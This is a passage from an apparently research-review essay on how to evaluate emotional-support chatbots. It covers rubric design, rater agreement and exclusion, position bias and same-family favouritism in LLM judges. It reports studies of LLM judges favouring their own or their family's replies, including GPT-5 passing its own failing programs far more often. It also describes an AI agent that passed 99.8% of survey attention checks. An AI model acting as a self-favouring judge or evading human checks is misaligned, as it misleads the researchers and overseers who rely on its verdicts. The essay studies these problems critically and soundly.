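On individual criteria, the match ranged from 91% for empathic understanding to 58% for noticing readiness for insight. With ties removed, guessing would match 50% of the time, and 58% of 71 cases is not reliably better. Pooling the individual verdicts gives 88% for exploration, 73% for insight and 74% for action, so ESC-Judge is fairly good at recognising exploration and less dependable on the later stages.

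### Dropping criteria that raters disagree on

ESC-Judge's cutoff of 0.5 keeps criteria that raters can apply consistently, but disagreement may also mean that a criterion is important and hard to judge. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed much less on the item about communicating understanding than on the one about practical advice, so the cutoff could drop the first and would keep the second. Most people would consider communicating understanding closer to empathy than giving practical advice.

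A pilot with 50 pairs is also too small for a strict cutoff. If two annotators choose between two equally common answers and their true kappa is 0.5, the kappa measured in the pilot could easily be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. A strict cutoff could also remove a criterion for rare but serious mistakes, because kappa tends to be low for rare faults.

Rewording a clause is safer than dropping it, but it doesn't guarantee a better measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five LLM judges apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and general dialogue. An editing model then clarified the clauses the judges disagreed on most. For the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither measure clearly improved. The edits to the summary rubric seem to have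 brought the judges' interpretations of the clauses closer to each other, but not to the experts'.

The best evidence for dropping criteria comes from *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which removed those on which LLM judges disagreed. This raised the judges' agreement with human labels on one benchmark from 0.604 to 0.743. However, the remaining criteria covered less, and some of the gain may have come from removing the hard ones. Agreement among the judges also correlated only weakly with their agreement with the human labels (0.13).

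Roy and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared rubrics from six sources. The rubric with the least agreement among three LLM judges (alpha 0.32) best predicted which answers people preferred, at 68.7%, compared with 68.2% for the rubric with the most agreement (alpha 0.58). A better policy than ESC-Judge's is to reword a disputed criterion once and test it on new dialogues. If raters still disagree, researchers can report the criterion separately and leave it out of the total.

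### Overall verdicts, separate axes and yes-or-no criteria

Judges who give an overall verdict can weigh all the merits of a reply in context, but researchers can't tell which merit decided the outcome. *EMPA* argues that such verdicts give too much credit to fluent writing and recommends separate checks backed by evidence from the conversation.

Separate verdicts help only if judges keep them separate. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this with ratings of student essays and of how well chatbots follow instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For instruction-following, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions in one prompt and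 0.464 when it answered each in its own prompt. GPT-4o answered yes far too often with the combined prompt. For essays the gain was smaller, and GPT-4o sometimes did better with the combined prompt. Still, these results are a good reason to give LLM judges one criterion at a time.

Overall scores sometimes agreed with human judgments more closely than scores from separate questions did. For instruction-following, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with human overall scores, compared with 0.464 for separate questions. Huynh and colleagues point out that counting yes answers weights every question equally, while people may consider some much more important.

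Yes-or-no criteria work best when the answer is visible in the text. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, wrote seven such criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, with advice from clinicians. Two people without clinical training applied the criteria to 64 replies, and their agreement had an overall kappa of 0.80. The two then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared LLM judges' answers with the agreed ones.

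Agreement depended on the question. One LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 1.00 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The wording of that question lists who counts as professional help, such as a doctor or a helpline, and excludes friends and family. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, where the majority vote of three LLM judges reached only 0.34. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is too abstract. The question also combines several behaviours, including encouraging a delusion, giving advice in line with it and expanding on it, so it fails the single-behaviour test in *PReMISE*.

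The wording usefully includes examples of replies that resemble a fault but aren't one. Telling a frightened user "you sound scared" doesn't count as validating the delusion, but agreeing that the user is under surveillance does. Without this distinction, a judge might penalise ordinary sympathy.

In other fields too, LLM judges tend to match people better on concrete criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed with experts on 78% to 84% of verdicts about whether a research plan met its requirements, but on only 50% to 66% about whether its steps were clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites CheckEval, which raised agreement by using yes-or-no checklists.

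| Format | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Judges can weigh merits in context | The reason for the verdict stays hidden |
| Verdict on each axis | Shows where a reply is stronger | Axes can overlap and leak into each other |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Specific and easier to check | Good replies often tie, and degrees are lost |

Yes-or-no criteria can produce ties, which are a serious drawback in pairwise judging. Two good replies to the woman in the example might both name a feeling, mention her father and avoid medical advice. A checklist would score them equally even if nearly every reader preferred one. Yes-or-no questions are therefore more useful for catching unsafe or dismissive replies before judges compare the rest.

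### Giving the rubric to LLM judges but not to people

According to the introduction and results section of *HEART*, only the LLM judges received the rubric. A diagram caption conflicts with this, but it is probably a mistake.

This design tests whether LLM judges given written criteria can predict the choices of people who weren't given any. That makes sense if researchers want to use the judges in place of ordinary raters. It also means shared instructions can't explain agreement between the judges and the people.

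But it makes differences between the groups hard to interpret. According to *HEART*, people gave more weight to attunement and helpful next steps, while LLM judges weighted the axes more evenly. This may be a real difference between people and models, or it may just as well be an effect of the rubric, since a list of five axes encourages judges to give them equal weight. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of LLMs with crowdworkers has the same problem, because only the LLMs received a guide and examples.

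Similarities between people's and LLM judges' explanations are also hard to interpret. *HEART* reports that when people and LLM judges chose the same reply, their explanations mentioned or omitted the same themes in 68% of cases. This figure can be high by chance because it counts shared omissions. If each side mentioned a given theme in 20% of its explanations, unrelated explanations would match in 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%, of cases. The researchers also sorted people's reasons into categories linked to the five axes, so reasons outside the rubric were less likely to show up.

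Researchers could separate these effects by testing both people and LLM judges with and without the rubric. If people with the rubric also weighted the axes evenly, the rubric would be the likely cause. If LLM judges predicted human choices just as well without it, the rubric would not be improving their accuracy. Reese and colleagues gave people and LLM judges the same criteria, so their results show how consistently both can apply those criteria, but not whether people without them would have objected to the same replies.

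Experiments outside emotional support suggest that rubrics and examples often help LLM judges. In Huynh and colleagues' essay tests, GPT-4o judged each criterion separately, with and without three sample essays and background information. The additions improved its agreement with people on all 13 criteria, for instance from 0.45 to 0.55 for word choice, but they significantly reduced Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on three of the five criteria for one essay task. The human raters kept their original rubric, so these results don't show how the additions would affect people.

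*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared a generic rubric with the original judging instructions for MT-Bench, a test of general chatbot ability. Switching to the original instructions raised the highest reliability that a single LLM judge could reach, however many questions it judged, from 0.623 to 0.798. Reliability here means how consistently different judges rank chatbots, not how well their judgments match people's.

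A rubric can also make a judge worse. Roy and colleagues selected criteria that had predicted human preferences in earlier data, yet the smallest of their three judges, Qwen3-32B, predicted preferences better without a rubric. They suggest that smaller models can't make good use of so many criteria. Before adopting a rubric for supportive replies, researchers should therefore test each judge with and without it, and see which verdicts better match the choices of people who haven't read the rubric.

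## Quality checks and the exclusion of raters

A rubric only helps if raters read the replies, so researchers add quality checks, which are items with a known or predictable answer, and exclude people who fail too many. The other items have no correct answers, so an unusual vote on them may reflect either carelessness or unusual taste.

### What each kind of check can detect

The simplest check is an instructed answer, in which researchers insert a sentence such as "For this pair, choose B" into a reply or a dialogue history. A rater who chooses A probably didn't read that text, because the correct answer doesn't depend on personal preference. Passing the check shows only that the rater read the inserted sentence.

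A pair with an obvious winner is closer to the real task. For the woman whose father is in a care home, researchers could pair a sensible reply with an irrelevant one, such as "Congratulations on the promotion!" But raters can get this right by skimming, and the correct answer to a subtler pair depends on the researchers' own taste. If they decided that the warm but generic reply was obviously better than the blunt but specific one, they would exclude raters who value specificity more than warmth.

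Researchers can see which checks are fair by trying them on people they know are paying attention. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests meant to detect AI on 211 people who took a survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests. The researchers relied instead on five tests that fewer than 2% failed.

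Repeated pairs can reveal careless raters without a known correct answer. The rater sees the same two replies again later, in the opposite order. Someone with a settled preference will usually pick the same reply again. Someone who picks at random will do so half the time, and someone who always picks the first reply never will. But careful raters can also change their minds about a close pair. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* that LLM judges also changed their verdicts, most often when the two answers were close in quality. Repeated pairs also fail to catch a rater who always picks the longer reply without reading either.

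Completion times can show that a rater was too fast. Suppose a dialogue history has 200 words and each of the two replies has 40. At 240 words a minute, reading everything takes 70 seconds, so a rater who answers in five seconds can't have read it all. But a rater who has just judged another pair with the same history needs only 20 seconds to read the new replies, so a single cut-off for all pairs could exclude careful people.

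Slow answers are harder to interpret, because the rater may have taken a break or consulted a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, expected survey respondents who used AI to finish sooner. The respondents they suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rule that excludes fast respondents is unlikely to catch the suspected AI users.

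Written reasons give the most information. "B noticed that this time he didn't know her" shows that the rater read the conversation, while "B is more empathetic" would fit any pair. Reasons can also explain why a careful rater disagrees with everyone else. But writing them makes the task much slower, and Casu's team decided that asking for one on every pair was too much for unpaid volunteers. *HEART*'s human raters did write reasons, but the paper doesn't describe using them to find careless raters.

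### HEART's exclusion rule

*HEART* excluded raters who failed at least half of the quality checks or had anomalous completion times. The paper does not report the number or form of the checks, which times counted as anomalous, or how many raters it excluded. One sentence places the checks before the raters' recruitment, so the checks may have been an entrance test. Such a test can't detect raters who later get tired or bored. If people made even half of the 42,000 comparisons, the 15 raters averaged about 1,400 each.

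How strict the rule was depends on these missing details. Suppose there were ten checks with two options each, and raters stayed in the study with four failures or fewer. A rater who answers at random would produce one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 386 have at most four failures, so this rater would pass 38% of the time. If the researchers allowed at most two failures, the random rater would pass in only 56 of the 1,024 cases, or 5.5% of the time. A careful rater with a 90% chance of getting each check right would still pass 93% of the time under this limit.

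The table also includes a third kind of rater, who reads 60% of the items and guesses on the rest. If she passes every check she reads, she passes 80% of the checks overall.

| Rule | Random rater survives | Part-time reader survives | 90%-accurate rater survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks, excluded at 5 failures | 38% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 20 checks, excluded at 10 failures | 41% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
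| 10 checks, at most 2 failures | 5.5% | 68% | 93% |
| 20 checks, at most 4 failures | 0.6% | 63% | 96% |

A cutoff of half is weak for two-option checks because a random rater fails half of them on average. Adding checks doesn't help, because the random rater's chance of being kept rises towards 50%. With a stricter cutoff, more checks do help to separate random raters from careful ones, but some careful raters are also excluded. If researchers allowed at most two failures in ten checks, they would lose about one careful rater in a pool of 15.

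The form of the checks matters just as much. If each check had five options, a rater answering at random would pass only about a fifth of them and would avoid exclusion under *HEART*'s rule less than 1% of the time. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether the rule was strict or lenient.

None of these rules deals well with raters who read carefully only some of the time, who are probably more common than those who guess throughout. Excluding them discards many good votes, but keeping them leaves many guesses in the data. Researchers could instead spread the checks across the task and discard only the batches in which a rater fails them, if they set that rule in advance.

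### The argument for exclusion

The case for excluding careless raters has four premises:

1. The study should measure the preferences of people who have read the dialogue history and both replies.
2. Some raters vote without reading them.
3. These votes distort the results.
4. Researchers can identify the raters responsible without also removing many careful ones.

Few people would dispute the first two. The third is also sound, although the distortion depends on how the careless raters vote. If a fifth of all votes are random, a chatbot that readers prefer 60% of the time wins only 58% of the time, so the chatbots look more alike than they are. Habits can distort the results more. For example, raters who always pick the longer reply favor whichever chatbot writes more.

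Random votes also make majorities less reliable. When 70% of readers prefer reply A, replacing one of five readers with someone who votes at random lowers the majority's chance of picking A from 84% to 78%, the same as with three readers.

The fourth premise is plausible when the check uses instructed answers or repeated pairs whose replies clearly differ. It is much less plausible when researchers identify careless raters by how often they disagree with other raters.

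### Excluding raters for disagreeing

Suppose four raters agree with each other 80% of the time, and a fifth agrees with each of them 50% of the time. Of the ten pairs of raters, six have 80% agreement and four have 50%, so raw agreement is 68%. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.36. Excluding the fifth rater raises kappa to 0.60.

Excluding the fifth rater raises agreement by the same amount whether she chose at random or held a minority view. She might, for instance, prefer practical help where the others prefer warmth, and agree with them only when one reply offers both. Researchers usually cite high agreement as evidence that raters respond to something in the replies that other people would notice too. That argument is circular if they have already removed the person who disagreed, because the exclusion produced part of the agreement.

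Excluding a rater can also change which chatbot looks better, and by how much. Suppose four of five raters choose chatbot X in 70% of pairs. If the fifth picks at random, X wins 66% of all votes, and excluding her correctly raises this to 70%. If she reads everything and chooses X in only 30% of pairs, X wins 62% of all votes. When one person in five shares her taste, 62% is the right estimate, and excluding her wrongly raises it to 70%.

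Repeating some pairs can often distinguish a rater who chooses at random from one who consistently disagrees with the others. Suppose researchers repeat 20 pairs and require the same choice on at least 15. A rater who chooses at random has a 2% chance of passing, while one who repeats her earlier choice 90% of the time has a 99% chance. If a rater passes, low agreement with the others is no reason to exclude her. Her written reasons would show whether she has a different idea of good support or just a habit, such as picking the longer reply.

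In November 2026, Casu and colleagues tested LLM judges based on diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing word by word. Six of the researchers' colleagues compared 120 pairs of general chatbot answers, with ties allowed. One annotator agreed with the other five at a rate of 0.49, while those five agreed among themselves at 0.56. The researchers excluded this annotator, and the remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47.

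A gap of 0.07 is weak evidence of carelessness. The agreement rate between two annotators on 120 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09. Averaging an annotator's agreement over five partners gives a more precise estimate, but one of the six annotators will always have the lowest agreement, and removing that person will always raise the group's average.

The sixth annotator may also have used ties differently. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were cases where one annotator called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Casu and colleagues acknowledge that written reasons would have shown how close two answers had to be for each annotator to call a tie.

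To their credit, the researchers disclose the exclusion and test whether it matters. On pairs where both the judge and the annotator chose an answer, the same LLM judge came first with five annotators and with all six, but the order in the middle changed, so first place is more certain than the rest of the ranking. The exclusion probably also raised the human scores used as a benchmark for the LLM judges, since including an annotator who disagreed more would tend to lower them. Each of the five annotators scored between 0.30 and 0.41 when compared with the other four, and the best LLM judge scored 0.32.

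*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests a statistical method for finding unreliable raters when there are no correct answers to check against. The tests include choices between two chatbot replies, but the mix of good and bad raters is simulated. Real raters with unusual tastes may be harder to distinguish from careless ones.

### Raters who use AI

The traditional checks can also miss language models. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that they were designed to catch people who answer carelessly or misunderstand the task, and a language model does neither. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract reproduced in District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An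 AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Westwood called such agents a potentially existential threat to online survey research.

That result shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) say Westwood conflates three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain an account on a survey platform without being noticed. They argue that he demonstrated only the second, and criticise him for withholding his code. One of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

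In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues then looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. Most of the flagged responses looked like they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers.

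The study relied on Prolific's own detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon reports that it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the detector. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, offers researchers twice the cost of a response if they find an AI agent in their study, but this doesn't replace an independent test. Catching all 125 surveys is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.4%, and the test covered only five AI systems.

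Zhang and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, provides a more independent check. It compared seven platforms with people who took the survey in person, 2.4% of whom failed at least one of the five effective tests. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, which is not reliably different from the in-person rate, and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
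|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's team | Likely automated respondents | 11–16% | At most 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure on any of five AI tests | 41.0% | 6.0–19.6% |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected AI help with written answers | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Zhang and colleagues' tests could also flag people who pasted text or looked up answers. Xu and Malkin looked for any AI help with written answers. They collected their data in the summer of 2025 and had only about 50 people in each of these two groups. Together, the studies suggest that fully automated respondents are still uncommon on the better platforms, and that people who get help from AI are a more immediate problem.

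This may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine AI agents and found that no single check reliably caught all of them, though written answers distinguished them from people best. Falling costs also weaken the argument that agents are too expensive to use for small payments.

Raters who copy a chatbot's choices add noise to pairwise judging and also bias it. Researchers test LLM judges against human votes, so copied votes make the judges appear to agree with people more than they do. Suppose an LLM judge matches 70% of genuine human votes and 86% of votes copied from another model. If a fifth of the votes are copied, the measured match is about 73%. Excluding raters for disagreeing with others could make this bias worse, because the copied votes may agree with each other unusually well.

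Seeing an AI suggestion can have a similar effect on people who make the final choice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, suggestions from a language model moved people's labels towards the model's. Testing the model against those labels raised its score on a common accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.56 for some labels. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

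Remedies exist, though each has drawbacks:

- Researchers can ask raters not to use AI. None of the 50 Prolific respondents whom Xu and Malkin asked showed signs of it, compared with four of 50 in the group they didn't ask. That difference could be chance. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, cite a study in which up to 24% of participants used AI despite such a request. They also warn that drawing attention to AI can make participants suspicious. In a blinded comparison, it might start raters guessing which reply came from a chatbot.
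- Blocking copy and paste seems to reduce AI use but may not improve the data. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of respondents gave irrelevant or one-word answers to open questions.
- A platform that verifies identities makes automated accounts harder to run, but doesn't stop a real person from asking a chatbot.
- Supervised sessions, for instance by video call, give the strongest assurance. They are expensive for hundreds of crowdworkers but feasible for a pool of 15, at least for part of the work.

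Comprehension questions also remain useful. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67% of suspected AI users answered one correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though current chatbots could answer it easily. The researchers suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Raters could do the same in pairwise judging, which is mostly clicking, so a fluent written reason doesn't prove that they read the replies.

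### What to fix in advance and report

Researchers should write down the exclusion rule before they see any votes. Otherwise they can try several cutoffs and keep the one that gives the best kappa or the winner they prefer. The rule should specify the number and form of the checks, how many failures lead to exclusion, the time limits, and whether exclusion removes all of a rater's votes or only some. It should also say how excluded raters are replaced, so that no pair is left with an even number of votes.

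Researchers should report how many people they excluded and why. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of how well people match photographs of unfamiliar faces, does this in one sentence. Under rules fixed in advance, it excluded 12 of 125 participants: six didn't finish, two took part more than once, one failed an attention check and three took longer than an hour. Readers can see from this breakdown that the attention check barely changed the sample.

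Studies should report win rates and agreement both with and without the excluded raters. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. The Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 without the flagged responses and was no longer reliably different from the in-person average. A reader who saw only one of the two Mechanical Turk figures wouldn't know how much the result depended on the exclusions.

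A sensible policy for supportive replies excludes raters who miss questions that tell them which answer to choose, or who don't repeat their own clear choices when shown the same pair again. It keeps raters who only disagree with the others. If one rater's votes change the ranking, the report should include the rankings with and without that rater. Researchers can also publish every rater's votes under a pseudonym, as Casu and colleagues did, so that others can apply a different exclusion rule.

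## LLM judges and the rule against judging one's own model family

LLM judges have their own biases, though they don't get bored or rush to earn more. They may pick whichever reply comes first, or favour replies written by related models. To limit this favouritism, *HEART* uses cross-family judging, in which an LLM does not judge replies from its own model family. For instance, a GPT judge may compare a Claude reply with a Llama reply, but not with a GPT reply.

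### One judgment, step by step

Suppose chatbot X wrote the warm but generic reply to the woman whose father is in a care home, and chatbot Y wrote the specific one. A careful comparison by LLM judges has six steps:

1. A program builds the prompt from the instructions, the dialogue history and the two replies. It labels X's reply A and Y's reply B, without naming the chatbots.
2. It adds the rubric, or a single criterion if each criterion gets its own prompt.
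3. The judge answers in a fixed format that the program can read, such as {"choice": "B", "strength": 3, "reason": "Refers to last night's visit"}. The program rejects answers in any other format.
4. The program swaps the replies, so that Y's becomes A, and asks again in a fresh conversation. A judge that still prefers Y's reply should now answer "A".
5. The program combines the two answers into one verdict.
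6. Other judges do the same, and the majority decides. With three judges, each pair takes six requests.

The wording and format of the prompt can affect the result. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had LLM judges compare chatbot answers that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. Its judges are told to choose "tie" whenever they are uncertain, while judges in *HEART* must pick a winner, so the same judge would call far more ties under the first instruction. Judges in *LLMAdBench* also give their choice before their reason. Since an LLM generates text in order, the stated reason can't have influenced the choice, unless the model also reasons before it answers. ESC-Judge avoids this by asking for the reasoning first.

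Researchers also differ in how they combine the verdicts from the two orders. Suppose a judge picks Y in one order and calls a tie in the other. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts this as a win for Y, while ESC-Judge counts it as a tie. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) averages the two verdicts, which gives Y three quarters of a win. If the judge picks a different reply in each order, all three methods count a tie.

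*HEART* randomised the order of the replies but doesn't mention asking LLM judges about each pair twice, once in each order. Random order alone doesn't show how many verdicts depended on position.

### How often the order decides the verdict

Awuni and colleagues showed four LLM judges every pair in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner after the swap. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

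A judge that tossed a coin each time would change its verdict in 50% of cases. If a judge instead picks its favourite reply with probability p each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 0.5. Rates above 50% therefore suggest that the order influenced the judge.

At the other extreme, a judge might ignore the content and pick the first reply with probability q. When the replies are swapped, it names a different winner with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

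Newer models do better but are still inconsistent. Ai and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent after the swap, counting changes to or from a tie. The most consistent judge's rate was 24.4%. The answers in each pair were nearly identical, which made the choice unusually hard. Replies from two leading chatbots may differ more, but probably not always.

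Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for one position, but it also discards information. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 40% of pairs when the order is swapped, and picks chatbot Y in 70% of the rest. If reversals count as ties, Y's win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. Order-sensitive judges therefore make chatbots look more alike than they are, so researchers should report the reversal rate beside the win rates.

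### The argument for cross-family judging

The argument for the rule starts from the principle that a ranking should depend on the replies, so replacing one competent judge with another shouldn't systematically help a particular chatbot. It also assumes that LLM judges give extra support to replies from their own family, that the quality of those replies doesn't justify the extra support, and that researchers can exclude the related judges without creating a worse problem.

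Few would dispute the aim. The evidence that judges favour their own family is strong, though not every model does so on every task. Whether quality justifies the extra support is harder to establish, because a judge can favour a related reply for several reasons:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does the rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours its own text | Only the model that wrote the reply gives it extra support | Yes, but excluding that one model would be enough |
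| The judge favours its family | Other models in the family also give extra support | Yes |
| The judge favours familiar wording | Support rises with how predictable the text is to the judge | Partly, because unrelated models can write alike |
| The reply is simply better | Judges from other families and people prefer it too | No, and it may exclude a good judge |

Suppose a GPT judge picks GPT's reply to the woman in 80% of comparisons. That figure alone is consistent with any row of the table. If Claude and Gemini judges also pick the reply 80% of the time, there is no sign of favouritism. If they pick it only 70% of the time, the GPT judge may be favouring its own text, other models in its family or familiar wording.

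### Separating favouritism from quality

Awuni and colleagues had a judge from each of four model families compare replies from those same families to 194 prompts. Each judge saw all six pairings of families in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. The researchers also tried a fifth family, Falcon, but left it out because its judge called a tie 88.5% of the time.

The results form a matrix with a row for each judge and a column for each family of replies. Each cell is the judge's average score for that family, counting a win as 1, a tie or reversal as ½ and a loss as 0. A cell of 0.60 is therefore like a win rate of 60%.

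An obvious way to check a judge for bias is to compare the scores in its row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies 0.620 and the other three families' replies an average of 0.460, a gap of 0.160 that looks like strong favouritism. The Yi judge's gap was −0.004, so by this method it seems impartial.

But the other judges also favored Qwen's replies, giving them 0.544 on average and Yi's only 0.421. Qwen's replies were stronger. A fairer method is to read down a column, comparing different judges' support for the same replies.

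| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average support for other families | Other judges' average support for this family | Difference along the row | Difference down the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

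Down the columns, all four judges favour their own family, and Yi's does so as much as Qwen's. The algebra shows why the methods differ. Write each cell as

support = 0.5 + b + g,

where b is how much better or worse than average the family's replies are, and g is the extra support from this particular judge. For a judge and its own family, the row difference is (4/3) × (b + g), while the column difference is (4/3) × g. Quality drops out of the column difference because every judge reads the same replies. Qwen's row difference of 0.160 consists of 0.084 from quality and 0.076 from the judge. For Yi, weak replies contribute −0.080 and almost exactly hide the same 0.076.

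The same-family lift, which is the average of the column differences, is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The row differences have the same average because the effects of strong and weak families cancel out. Comparing along rows therefore gives the right overall lift but misidentifies which judges are biased.

The relevant comparison for the cross-family rule is with a judge from neither family in the pair, and that difference is smaller than 6.7 points. The 6.7 points include the other judges' bias towards their own families. For example, when the Yi judge compares Qwen with Yi, its bias towards Yi lowers Qwen's score. If all judges favour their own family equally, dividing 6.7 by 4/3 removes this effect and leaves about 5 points.

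A 5-percentage-point increase in win rate turns an even match into 55 to 45, which is worth about 35 points on *HEART*'s rating scale. GPT-5 leads Polaris 4.0 by only eight points, so favouritism of this size could easily reverse their order. This doesn't show that favouritism produced *HEART*'s ranking.

The same-family lift stayed positive in all of Awuni and colleagues' checks, but it was 6.6 points when smaller judges repeated part of the test and only 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. Two people also judged 400 of the pairs, and controlling for their choice on the pairs where they agreed barely changed the lift. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48, and the researchers had excluded a third annotator partly for disagreeing with both, so the human check could have missed smaller differences in quality.

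The choice of judges also changed individual outcomes. Panels in which one judge shared a family with a candidate gave a different result from the full panel of four on 18.5% of pairs. Removing any one family from a balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results, so favouritism doesn't explain all of the difference.

These figures may not apply to current chatbots that offer emotional support. All four families are older open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the prompts came from general tests of chatbot ability. People's reasons for preferring an answer to a general question may have little to do with empathy.

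### Evidence that the extra support is a mistake

The column method controls for the quality of the replies, but a judge might still recognize the merits of its own family's work better than other judges do. Pombal and colleagues tested this with criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. A judge that passes a program that fails the test has made a mistake.

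Most of the 12 judges made this mistake more often for their own programs than for those of unrelated models. GPT-5, an extreme case, was 20 times as likely to pass a failed test when it had written the program. Strong models fail mainly on hard problems, where mistakes are also harder to spot, but GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most groups of problems of similar difficulty. On simple writing instructions, the effect was much smaller and usually not statistically significant.

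Pombal and colleagues also used medical chats with yes-or-no criteria, some of which require subjective judgment. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about four points out of 100, but the Llama judges didn't favour themselves. The reference for these chats was the majority vote of five other LLM judges, so the bonus is weaker evidence of a mistake than the failed tests are.

Two of their findings suggest that self-preference is a particular risk in pairwise judging of empathy. It was clearly stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave a score. In the medical chats, it was also stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy.

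The main evidence on the other side comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten LLMs each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated all the sets without knowing who had chosen them. Other people had written the elements, so the sets contained none of the models' own wording. Even so, a simple classifier identified which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

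Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average ratings. After the researchers accounted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's choices, an advantage of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale remained. It disappeared when they dropped two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. Dropping judges can affect a result, but a different analysis with all ten also found no significant self-preference.

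Chae and colleagues conclude that much of the self-preference in other studies may come from poor measurement. They cite a study that attributes almost 90% of it to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. This is a good reason to distrust raw win rates, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 was so much more lenient with its own failed programs. An experiment without written replies also can't rule out favouritism towards a chatbot's writing style.

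### Own text, family or familiar wording

The cross-family rule is stricter than necessary if judges favour only their own text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models, two from each of four families, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them.

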